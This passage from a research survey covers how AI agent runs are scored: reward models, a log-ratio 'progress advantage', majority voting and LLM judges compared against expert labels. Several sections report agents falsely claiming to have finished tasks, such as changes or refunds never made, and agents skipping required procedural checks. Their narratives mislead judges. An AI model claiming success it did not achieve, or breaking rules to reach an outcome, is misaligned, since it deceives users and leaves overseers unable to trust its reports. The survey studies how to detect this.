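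More data of this kind wouldn't fix some of the method's weaknesses. If the language model misses that the shirt was polyester, it labels a failed run as a success. The tasks are ones that an exploring agent happened to complete, so they may be easier than what users ask for. The failures are also artificial, so a model trained to detect a swapped size has no training examples of an agent reporting a purchase it never made.

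*AgentRM* (2025) compares three ways to build a scorer. The explicit version explores many continuations of a run, uses their final results to estimate how valuable each step was, and trains a model to predict that value. The implicit version trains a model only on the final results of whole runs, and scores each step by how far that model's probabilities have moved from their values before training. The third version prompts a language model to judge the candidates, without training it. The explicit version generally worked best.

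*AgentRM* took its training scores from environments that have their own measures of success, so the method needs true outcomes on some tasks, though not from people. Training a reward model to choose among the agent's attempts carried over to unseen tasks better than training the agent itself on a few tasks, which carried over poorly. Across nine tasks, most of them unseen, the reward model raised the agent's average score by 8.8 points. It also raised the score of a larger agent, built on Llama 3 70B, by 12.6 points.

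### How well reward models do now

Both of these papers are old for this field, and they mainly measured how much an agent improved, which is only indirect evidence of how often the reward model was right. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a more direct test, Plan-RewardBench. It contains 1,171 pairs of runs in which an agent uses software tools. The scorer has to pick the better run of each pair, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

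The pairs cover planning (484 pairs), recovery from tool errors (361), requests the available tools can't help with (275) and requests the agent should refuse (51). About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various models, and the rest contain deliberate faults. Some of these faults are very small edits to a good run, in which a language model keeps every tool call and changes only the agent's text, for example so that it relies on a constraint the user has since dropped. In most categories, the two runs in a pair have similar lengths, so a scorer can't do well by simply preferring the longer one.

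The labels come from language models. Three judges score each run from 1 to 5, and the median becomes the run's score. If the scores differ by two or more points, or the judges disagree about a critical fault, the run gets another review, and Wang and colleagues discard it if it remains ambiguous. Another judge then compares the two runs in each pair directly, and the pair is kept only if that judge agrees with the scores. Two people also chose the better run in 291 pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the category, but this doesn't show how often they agreed with the model judges.

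The best of six reward models, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 69.2% across the benchmark's seven splits, and the best prompted judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%. Size alone didn't explain the results, since a reward model with 27 billion parameters averaged 52.8% and one with 7 billion averaged 67.0%. These are general-purpose reward models. A specialised model built from synthetic agent runs, as in ARMAP, might do better on its own kind of task.

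The averages combine very different results. The reward models were near chance at recognising a good refusal (49% to 59%), while GPT-5 reached 84.8%. On the hardest planning conversations, GPT-5 got only 45.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 47.5%. That split has only 73 pairs, so neither result is clearly below chance, but it's odd for strong models to do no better than chance. The altered runs may be very convincing, or some of the panel's labels may be wrong.

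Wang and colleagues also broke accuracy down by the number of turns in the run:

| Turns | Language model judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Reward models perform almost at chance on the longest runs. They also do poorly on short runs, but probably more because of the kind of task than the length, since requests that no tool can help with average only 2.2 turns.

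When Wang and colleagues measured length in tokens instead, the judges' accuracy declined more steeply. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, and several scorers fell below chance above 32,000. The steeper decline may be because a judge that compares two runs has to read both at once. This is plausible, but the benchmark is a weak test of the decline because no run is longer than about 30,000 tokens. Only comparisons between the longest runs can exceed 32,000, and there can't be many of those.

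Scorers repeatedly rated agents that made unnecessary tool calls above agents that simply answered the question, and gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything. When a user changed a request midway, weaker scorers often gave a higher score to the run that completed the original plan.

Even a scorer with these faults can help choose among attempts. Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in a tool-use benchmark. Choosing among the four at random scored 49.3, choosing with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 52.1, and choosing with Qwen-Plus scored 55.1. Always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5.

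### A score from two versions of the same model

Reinforcement learning makes the actions that earned reward more likely and other actions less likely. If the model from before this training is still available, comparing it with the trained model shows which actions the training encouraged. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, from June 2026, turns this comparison into the progress advantage, a score for agent runs.

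Let $s_t$ be everything in the run up to some point and $a_t$ the next token the agent writes. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a model gives to that token. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

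Consider a single point $s$ in the run. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the reward the agent can expect from writing $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, less any later penalties. The best probabilities at this point maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s, a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

subject to adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each token to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, gives

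$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

$V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is also the value of being at $s$, meaning what the agent can expect if it acts optimally from there, with penalties included. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

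In reinforcement learning, the right-hand side is the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than what the agent could already expect at that point. We can compute the left-hand side from the two models' probabilities alone.

Earlier work had treated the same log-ratio as the reward. That is valid when the agent's words fully determine what comes next, as in a written proof. But when a customer or a tool can respond in several ways, the reward for an action equals the log-ratio plus $V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]$, and $V$ can't be computed from the two models. The advantage avoids this problem because $Q$ already averages over the possible responses.

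The result is exact only for a model that training has fully optimised, and outsiders can't check how close a released model is to that point. Many developers limit how far training changes the model by clipping each update, without an explicit penalty. The paper argues that clipping has approximately the same effect as a penalty when the changes are small.

The advantage is defined by the reward used in training, which may differ from what the current user wants. If training rewarded confident replies, they will score well even when the agent fails the task.

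### From tokens to a run score

The log-ratio gives one number per token, so the evaluator has to combine these numbers into a score for each step, and the step scores into a score for the run. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a cancellation that the rules don't allow. The agent refuses in run A and cancels the ticket in run B. The invented figures below are average log-probabilities per token, with $\beta$ set to 1.

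| Run | Step | Trained model | Reference model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Look up the booking | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| A | Read the fare rules | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| A | Refuse to cancel | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | Look up the customer's profile | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | Look up the booking | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | Cancel the ticket | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

An advantage of 0.4 means the trained model gives a typical token in the step about 1.5 times the probability the reference model does, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. Averaging over the steps gives 0.4 for run A and 0.5 for run B, so run B scores higher despite the forbidden cancellation. Using the lowest step instead gives 0.3 for run A and −0.2 for run B, so run A scores higher. Adding up the steps would also favour run B, and tends to favour long runs when most steps score above zero.

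*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* tests 25 combinations of such rules and finds that none is best in every case. For choosing among attempts, averaging the token scores in each step and then taking the lowest step score worked well. For predicting success in airline conversations, the best rule took the highest token score in each step and averaged these over the steps. For retail conversations, the best rule took the lowest token score in the last step, perhaps because a single tool call near the end often settles a return or an exchange.

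### What the progress advantage predicts

In the main test, agents made eight attempts at each task in four benchmarks, and each method picked one attempt. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5-9B:

| How the attempt is chosen | Tool calls (BFCL) | Shopping (WebShop) | Office tasks (AgentDojo) | Airline (τ²-bench) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.5% | 26.4% | 89.0% | 64.8% | 54.7% |
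| By a reward model trained on user chats | 42.5% | 26.0% | 86.6% | 64.0% | 54.8% |
| By progress advantage | 42.5% | 42.0% | 91.8% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Perfectly | 48.0% | 49.0% | 94.8% | 78.0% | 67.5% |
| No choice: one run without random sampling | 42.5% | 21.0% | 94.8% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

On average, selecting by the progress advantage gave 58% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. For the smaller Gemma 4 model, the figure was 46%. Most of the gain came from shopping and airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, an agent that ran once and always took its most likely next token did as well or better.

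The other test was predicting whether a run had succeeded. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On airline tasks, the progress advantage averaged 0.78 over four agents, and a judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.64. On retail tasks, the judge was better, at 0.82 against 0.67. There were only 50 airline tasks, and one agent succeeded on 12% of them, so the AUROC for that agent depends on six successful runs.

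These results also benefit from choosing the best combining rule for each task after the fact. With 25 rules and only 50 runs, one rule is likely to look good by luck. The paper reports that a single fixed rule still beats the other methods. When each signal could use its own best rule, the ratio averaged 0.73 over eight settings, compared with 0.68 for the trained model's probabilities alone and 0.70 for the reference model's. Comparing the two models adds some predictive power, but either model alone provides a good part of it.

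Computing the score requires the probability that each of the two models assigns to every token the agent wrote. Most commercial models can't be used for scoring because their developers keep the earlier versions private. The agent being tested can still be closed, as long as its run is available as text. A pair of Gemma 4 models scored airline runs by two Qwen agents with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. Each scoring model processes the whole record once, which takes little compute compared with a judge that makes several calls.

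Even with open models, the published base model is often not the exact one from which reinforcement learning started. To measure the effect of this mismatch, the researchers trained a small model on two puzzle games, so that they had the exact starting model as a reference, and picked one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where every move works as intended, using the true reference led to a successful pick every time, while substituting the base model gained only 4.1 points over a random pick. In FrozenLake, where a move works only 80% of the time, the substitute did about as well as the true reference, but both fell far short of perfect selection.

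### Voting among repeated attempts

An evaluator who has only the agent can let it attempt the task many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Mathematicians' problems suit this well, since their answers are short and easy to compare. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, write the resulting majority-vote reward as

$$y^* = \arg\max_a \big|\{i : \hat{y}_i \equiv a\}\big|, \qquad R_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \equiv y^*]$$

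where $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer from attempt $i$ and $\equiv$ means that two answers are equivalent, as 1/2 and 0.5 are. An attempt gets 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The "majority" here is only the largest group and may contain less than half of the attempts.

Voting works when the agent's wrong answers differ from one another. If 10 of 32 attempts are correct and the other 22 are split among eleven wrong answers, the correct answer wins with less than a third of the votes. Voting fails when many attempts make the same mistake. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 18 attempts that share a wrong answer, 10 correct ones and 4 with other wrong answers. The vote rewards all 18 and none of the 10, so only the remaining 4 attempts are scored correctly.

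The vote would also put the agent's success rate on this problem at 18/32, or 56%, when the true rate is 31%. If a problem has only one correct answer, the vote can overestimate the success rate but never underestimate it, because all the correct attempts are in the same group and the winning group is at least as large.

The false-majority share is the proportion of problems on which the most common answer is wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that this share rises sharply as problems get harder. The last column below follows from their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from 2024, with 16 attempts per problem.

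| Benchmark | Single attempt correct | Majority correct | False-majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024 (hardest) | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% |

The vote is more accurate than a single attempt at every difficulty level, but on the hardest problems its answer is wrong four times out of five. Current models find these problems much easier, though the same pattern probably holds on problems that are hard for them.

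A related measure, reward accuracy, can be high even when the answer that wins the vote is wrong. Suppose no attempt is correct and the most common answer appears in 6 of 32 attempts. The vote wrongly rewards those 6 but correctly gives the other 26 zero, so 81% of the rewards are right. Shen and colleagues measured a reward accuracy of 61% on AIME 2024 for the small Qwen3-1.7B while it was training on such votes. The false-majority share is a better measure for an evaluator who wants to know whether the winning answers are correct.

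More attempts make the majority answer more reliable only if the agent's most likely answer is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish wrong majorities caused by bad luck in a small sample from those that occur because the agent's most likely answer is wrong. For a problem with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the chance that one attempt is correct and $m$ the odd number of attempts. If $\rho$ is above one half, the chance of a wrong majority is at most $e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$, which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. If $\rho$ is below one half, the chance of a correct majority has the same upper bound. If an agent is right 60% of the time, the majority is correct about 68% of the time with 5 attempts and 98% with 101. If it is right 40% of the time, those figures are 32% and 2%.

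*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a large enough vote will almost certainly be wrong. This error can't be detected from the votes alone, because 18 matching answers out of 32 look the same whether they are right or wrong.

Other information from the attempts can sometimes let a correct minority win. Mehrish and Vascon give more weight to attempts whose reasoning is similar and whose tokens had high probability. They show that with similarity alone, a correct group of $n$ attempts can beat a wrong group of $m$ only if its members are more than $(m-1)/(n-1)$ times as similar to one another as the wrong group's members are. For 10 correct attempts against 18 wrong ones, this threshold is about 1.9. Including token probability lowers the threshold if the correct attempts have higher probabilities than the wrong ones, and raises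 it if they have lower probabilities.

Evidence from outside the agent seems more promising in principle. Liao and colleagues have a small model rewrite each attempt as a program, then run the program and give the attempt extra votes if the output matches the attempt's answer. If a confirmed attempt counts as five votes and any other as one, 10 correct attempts with 5 confirmed beat 18 wrong ones with 2 confirmed, by 30 votes to 26. The actual gains were modest, with the vote's accuracy rising from 19.2% to 20.8% on AIME and from 65.0% to 65.5% on MATH-500. Shen and colleagues train a checker on problems with known answers, but the score then depends on labels again.

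### Runs that change something

All of these results are for short answers. Many agents leave behind a changed database, an edited file or a sent message, and it's less clear what to compare when taking a vote across their runs. The final replies are unreliable, since an agent can report a successful refund in every attempt without issuing one. Comparing the end states is better, but two correct refunds can differ in their timestamps and reference numbers, so someone has to decide which differences matter. A comparison that covers only the refund will again miss a skipped eligibility check.

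A task may also have many correct results. Suppose a user wants a restaurant table at any time between seven and eight, and an agent makes ten attempts. Two book a table for 7:00, two for 7:15 and two for 7:30, while four fail to book anything. "No booking" is the largest group and wins the vote, although six attempts succeeded. Failures could often form the largest group, because every agent that gives up early leaves the database unchanged. When there are several correct results, the vote can also underestimate the success rate, which can't happen when there is only one. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem in their customer service tasks by writing each one to have a single correct end state, but ordinary requests rarely have only one.

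Attempts that use tools can also share errors unrelated to reasoning, for example when a search tool returns the same outdated page every time. Liao and colleagues come closest to testing votes on such attempts. They let a model call tools while solving maths problems, then used votes over the results to train it. Performance got worse, which they attribute to both reasoning mistakes and tool mistakes such as malformed code. The evidence is limited because the answers were still short and the test measured the effect of training, not the accuracy of the votes.

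Finally, every attempt has to start from the same situation. Nobody can take back a sent email, and an agent that tries to refund an order a second time faces a different task from the first. A simulated copy of the environment that resets between attempts solves this. Without one, the evaluator usually gets only one run per request and can't take a vote across attempts.

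## How closely do the scores match expert verdicts, and which failures do they miss?

In April 2025, Lù and colleagues tested how well judges of web agents match expert verdicts. Their benchmark, AgentRewardBench, contains 1,302 runs by four agents on tasks such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in business software. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures.

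| Scorer | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the last page's accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reading the last screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, reading the last screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Murty and colleagues' judge, reading summaries of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own checking programs | 83.8% | 55.9% |

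The experts had passed only about 27% of these runs, which lowers precision. At that rate, the best judge's figures imply that it accepted around 14% of failed runs. If half the runs had succeeded, the same judge's precision would have been about 86%. The 70% ceiling is still the relevant figure for filtering runs from an agent that usually fails.

Precision also varied with the kind of task. The GPT-4o judge reached 94.6% on simple tasks in business software and 63.0% on tasks that depend on images.

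The checking programs rarely passed a failed run, but they rejected 44% of the successful ones. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park would fail, because the program accepted only the park's name. Such errors affected some agents more than others. On the WebArena tasks, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%, while the programs gave them 25.6% and 29.5%. The programs also reversed the ranking of the two agents on WorkArena++, a set of harder business tasks.

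Lù and colleagues cite this as a reason not to rely on the programs, but their GPT-4o judge also reversed the order of the same two agents on the same two benchmarks. On WebArena, the judge scored them 50.0% and 52.6%, a difference of only two runs.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested newer judges against AgentRewardBench's labels. Their precision was 77% to 89%, well above the previous best, but their sensitivity was only 35% to 65%. By contrast, Kev-4B, a small model built to return decisions instead of written text, had a sensitivity of 88.0% and a precision of 65.3%. Its F1 of 75.0% was the highest in the test, about the same as the GPT-4o judge's 75.9% in 2025. The newer judges seem to have become stricter more than they have improved. However, none of them received screenshots, so they may have rejected some good runs for lack of evidence.

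### What the judges got wrong

Lù and colleagues reviewed the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge but didn't count how often each kind occurred. The most telling mistakes happened when the agent misread the screen and the judge relied on its account. One user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row, but its reasoning described this as the requested item. The judge had no screenshot to check this against, and passed the run.

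An agent's reasoning can also mislead a judge about what the agent did. In one office task, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its own explanation.

Other mistakes had less to do with the agent's account of what it did. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent found the driving time the user wanted but reported the task as impossible. The judge saw that the time was on the screen and passed the run.

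Judges are especially poor at finding side effects, such as an extra product in an order. When Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge whether runs had side effects, only about 7% of those it flagged did. The newer judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* reached an F1 of 27% to 34% on side effects, compared with 84% to 90% for detecting that an agent was repeating itself. The side-effect figures are based on just 19 positive cases, but a large gap makes sense because repetition is visible in the list of actions, while recognising a side effect requires working out what the user didn't want.

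### The Universal Verifier against human labels

Rosset and colleagues reported much lower false positive rates for the Universal Verifier. They tested it on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Their own experts labelled 140, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled the other 106. The table shows agreement on outcomes. The false negative rate is the share of successes a judge rejects.

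| Judge (model) | Internal: false positives | Internal: false negatives | Internal: kappa | Browserbase: false positives | Browserbase: false negatives | Browserbase: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
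| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected about three in ten successes.

The internal result is probably optimistic because Rosset and colleagues used these 140 runs to develop the verifier, so its rules may fit these runs better than new runs. Judging by the published rates, only about 59 of the runs were failures, which is too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 5%.

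The Browserbase runs are a better test, but the Browserbase figures above use labels finalized after annotators had seen the verifier's verdict. Each annotator first judged a run without knowing the verdict, although they could see the verifier's unscored rubric. They then read the verdict and the reasons for it, and said whether they agreed. Rosset and colleagues report agreement at both stages, and the following counts reproduce their rates.

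| Human labels | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected | Kappa, verifier and humans | Kappa between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verdict | 11 | 18 | 4 | 73 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| After seeing the verdict | 11 | 6 | 4 | 85 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The verifier accepted 15 runs in both rows. Its kappa rose because the annotators changed their minds about a dozen runs that it had rejected, and the false negative rate fell from 0.62 to 0.35 for the same reason. (The 0.58 in the earlier table is an average over three runs of the verifier.)

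Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. This holds only for the labels people gave after reading the verifier's reasoning. For the labels they gave beforehand, kappa was 0.39 between the verifier and humans and 0.57 between annotators.

Some of the changed labels were clearly corrections. One annotator had given an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS collection point because they sounded like normal UPS services, but no screenshot showed them. But annotators may also defer to a detailed and confident explanation, and 31 of the 34 individual verdicts that changed went from success to failure. Showing some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict would have revealed how much they deferred. Using the revised labels also puts the older judges at a disadvantage, since the annotators never read those judges' reasons.

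The verifier agreed with people less about process, with a kappa of 0.59 on the internal runs and 0.43 on the Browserbase runs. Kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.36 to 0.45, depending on how they gave their judgement and whether they had seen the verifier's.

### A better pipeline or a better model?

Rosset and colleagues also ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2 to check whether the Universal Verifier was better only because it used a newer model. On the internal runs, the change reduced the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge from 0.45 to 0.10 but raised its false negative rate from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge's kappa fell. They conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design.

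The Universal Verifier's advantage in overall agreement seems to come from more than its underlying model. Even with the older GPT-4o used for every step, it reached a kappa of 0.53 on the internal runs, higher than either rival did with GPT-5.2. But with GPT-4o it also accepted 36% of the failed runs, so its near-zero false positive rate depends on the model as well. Upgrading to GPT-5.2 also helped WebVoyager's judge considerably on the Browserbase runs, closing about half of the gap in kappa.

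Elaborate judging methods helped less with phone agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by phone agents, just over half of them successful, and had two to four graduate students label each one. They compared five existing judging methods with a simple one that gives a model the task, the list of actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. With Gemini 3 Flash, the simple judge was right 90.9% of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before they discussed their differences.

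None of the five methods was significantly better than the simple judge with any of the five models tested. WebJudge was 3.1 percentage points less accurate than the simple judge and used 20 times as many tokens. Across all the methods, the choice of method affected accuracy more than the choice of model, so a poor method can greatly reduce accuracy. When the researchers left out the two weakest methods, the choice of model mattered more.

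The difference between the two studies may come from the tasks. Many phone tasks end in a visible change, such as a new alarm or a switched setting, and with most models, a judge that saw only the last screenshot was already right at least 80% of the time. Many of the web tasks ask for information, and one wrong figure in a long reply can make the run a failure, so checking each claim separately should help more on the web tasks.

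Wang and colleagues also found that, among the runs almost every method misjudged, the methods mostly rejected good runs with one model and mostly accepted bad ones with another. Two judges with similar accuracy can therefore bias a measured success rate in opposite directions.

### Published success rates after rescoring

Replacing a lenient judge can change a published result considerably. Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to rescore runs by Fara-7B and a GPT-5-based agent on three benchmarks that each have their own judge.

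| Benchmark | Agent | Original judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager fell by half. GPT-5 stayed ahead on every benchmark, but its lead on WebVoyager grew from 16 points to 33 because the lenient judge had inflated the weaker agent's score more.

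The new figures are probably too low, since the verifier also rejects some successful runs. If its error rates on the Browserbase runs applied to WebVoyager, Fara-7B's true success rate would be about 49%, or about 55% with the internal error rates. Either way, the original 74.6% looks much too high.

### When experts disagree about success

All these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had passed. They call this a false positive rate of 0.27, but in standard terms the original labels had a precision of 73%. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the share of disputed labels is about 14% to 44%), and the review covered only runs labelled as successes, so it could not find successes that the first experts had missed.

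One disputed run looks like a plain mistake. The task was to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. But the two groups also define success differently. Lù and colleagues record side effects separately, so an agent that buys the right product and an unwanted extra can still succeed. Rosset and colleagues would almost always count that run as a failure.

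In other cases, Rosset and colleagues are more lenient. They pass an agent that stops before a payment it has no permission to make. Lù and colleagues use the cereal left in the cart as an example of a judge's error, but it might count as a success under Rosset and colleagues' rules.

So a judge can score lower on one benchmark because it applies another's definition of success. If the 30 runs are typical, a judge that followed Rosset and colleagues' rules perfectly would reject about a quarter of the runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes, which would limit its measured sensitivity to about 73%. This may explain some of the newer judges' low sensitivity, but it would not fully explain a figure as low as 35%.

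### Long desktop tasks

A single label for a run of several hundred steps gives little idea of what a judge understood. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. For each step of the runs, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The annotation took more than 5,000 hours.

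The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which received the whole run in one request. The first four rows below show macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" and "no" answers so the rarer answer counts equally. The last row shows the share of subgoals whose final status was right.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | A second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is this step for? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
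| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Was the subgoal complete by the end? | 94.1% | 95.6% |

The judge recognised completed subgoals nearly as well as people did but was much worse at recognising infeasible ones. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at its highest reasoning effort. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer finds more ways the agent could still have succeeded. Some of these cases are hard for people too, since a menu option that seems to be missing may be in an unopened submenu.

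An agent that correctly gives up on an impossible subgoal could get a lower process score if the judge marks stopping as a mistake.

The 94.1% is also less reassuring for whole tasks, because it is measured on individual subgoals and *OSWorld-Pro* ranks agents by how often they complete every feasible subgoal. With an average of 9.2 subgoals per task, and if errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in only about 57% of tasks, and a second human in about 66%. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, which would raise both figures, and a task's overall verdict can be right despite an error on one subgoal.

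### False success

Agents often say they have finished when they haven't. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a run from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer wanted all of their pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple V-neck. The agent replied that both changes were complete, and the simulated customer left satisfied. Two automatic scores of the customer's satisfaction were 7 out of 7, and a human panel gave the conversation 5.5. But the agent had left one of the orders unchanged, although it made 12 of the 13 tool calls correctly.

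Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it false success when an agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the system shows that it did not. Advani measured how common this is in two collections of runs where programs check the final state. For τ²-bench, Advani used word patterns to sort the agents' last messages into claims of success, admissions of failure and unclear cases. A person who checked 200 of the clear cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

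| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 1,879 | 76% |

The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can check the state of the system independently, which may be why false success is so rare there. Other explanations are hard to rule out with only one such domain. The AppWorld figure covers only agents that sometimes reported failure, and only the runs in which they reported a result.

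Rates also differed between models. On τ²-bench, 13% of GPT-5.2's failures were false successes, compared with 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its written reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. In *RUIBench* (2026), where the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots, they claimed success at the end of 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts. Telling the agent when an individual action had failed reduced such claims only slightly, because every action can work while the task still fails.

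Advani then tested whether judges could tell false successes from real ones in 295 τ²-bench runs, using five models and several prompts. The best AUROC was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved it when the agent's last message was left out. A judge given the benchmark's full task description, including the expected actions, scored 0.63.

The judges seemed to respond to confident language. Three of them rated runs with wording such as "successfully" as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure. In AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of commands, they tended to treat a long, complex list as a sign of success. None scored above 0.54, and some did worse than guessing.

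Confident language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message raised Claude's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The prompts may have made the task harder than necessary. They allowed only a verdict and a confidence level in the response, so models that don't reason before answering couldn't work through the run first. The judges were also older than most of the agents they were judging. A judge built on GPT-5.4 gave 1 out of 7 to another false success described in *GAUGE*, in which an airline agent rebooked a trip incorrectly.

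Advani trained much simpler classifiers that did better than the judges. They counted words and word pairs, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on τ²-bench tasks absent from the training data. The AppWorld classifiers counted commands instead and reached up to 0.95, partly because agents that falsely claimed success often read data repeatedly without changing anything. If people reviewed the 10% of τ²-bench runs that each method ranked most suspicious, one of the classifiers would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

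These classifiers need labels, though, so a company with no way to check outcomes couldn't train one. Advani trained them on runs whose true outcomes the benchmarks' programs had determined. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83.

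Agents also sometimes break the rules to reach the right final state, as in the refund without an eligibility check. Advani cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counts as successes. A judge that passes these runs agrees with the benchmark's program, so comparing the two can't show whether the judge detects the violations.

### Why a judge can look good on one test and poor on the other

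The Universal Verifier has a false positive rate of 0.01 to 0.08, while some judges can barely detect false success. These results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways.

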